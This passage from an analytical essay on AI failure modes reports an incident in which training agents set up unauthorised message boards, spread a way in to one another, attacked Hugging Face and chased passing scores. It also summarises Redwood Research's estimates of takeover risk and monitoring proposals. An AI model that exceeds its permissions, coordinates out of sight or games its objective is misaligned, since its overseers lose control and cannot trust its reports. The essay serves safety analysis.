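The figure of 20,000 is only an illustration, because the METR investigators give the total as "tens of thousands". The assumption of a single repeated task is also false, because the agents had many different tasks.

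A more basic problem is that the agents influenced each other. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent found and shared a way in. Seven hundred agents that join in after reading the same messages are closer to one independent sample than to 700. To measure how consistently such an attack occurs, researchers would have to run the whole group many times in a secure copy of the environment, with no contact between runs.

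Part of the incident happened more than once. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the messages there. New agents started on the evening of July 7, and some were exchanging messages within about 20 hours. The tendency to set up a message board therefore seems fairly consistent. There is no comparable evidence for the attack on Hugging Face.

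### What follows for safety work

Even if accidents turn out to be more common than the pursuit of a wrong goal, they may not matter more. That also depends on how much harm each failure does and whether failures happen together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of situations. The copies might fail independently, or they might all fail in the same 1% of situations.

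| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies that fail | 10 | 10 |
| Variance / Error | 0.99 | 0 |
| Chance that at least one copy fails | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | practically 0 | 1% |

Shared failures are far more dangerous if a disaster requires many copies to fail at once, but an inconsistent system is worse if a single mistake is enough, as it might be at a power plant. A high share of error from variance is reassuring only when other copies or people can catch an isolated mistake before it does harm.

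Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that the danger from wrong goals will grow because more capable systems will have more access and less supervision, and will be better at causing trouble or escaping control. More access and less supervision would also make accidents worse. But Redwood Research expects more capability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely. If so, the training developers use to make agents reliable could replace erratic failures with strategic ones.

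Its guesses at the risk, which it calls very uncertain, rise steeply as AI becomes more capable. Without specific countermeasures, it rates the risk from an AI that triples the pace of AI research as about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. For an AI just capable enough to automate that research fully, the figure is 25%. On this view, wrong goals deserve attention even though they cause few of today's failures.

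The three kinds of failure require different work. For accidents, one commenter on RobertM's post recommended STAMP and STPA, engineering methods that look for missing or inadequate controls across a whole system rather than for a single faulty part. To address reward hacking, developers need better objectives and training that rewards an agent for reporting a broken task. Since the incident, OpenAI has said that it is expanding such training. To find untrained goals, developers need tests that a model can't easily recognise and monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

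Developers' risk assessments need to cover all three. Even if Anthropic is right that it would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview, that doesn't rule out an incident like the one in July, when the agents pursued an ordinary aim, a passing score, and discussed it openly in their reasoning. Assessments should also report what a model does when its task is impossible, when its tools fail and when it can contact other agents.

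According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The answers would help separate trained goals from untrained ones, which the variance share can't do. Companies can take some precautions without those answers, since strict isolation and narrow permissions would have made the July attack much harder whether the agents were confused, chasing a score or pursuing a goal of their own.
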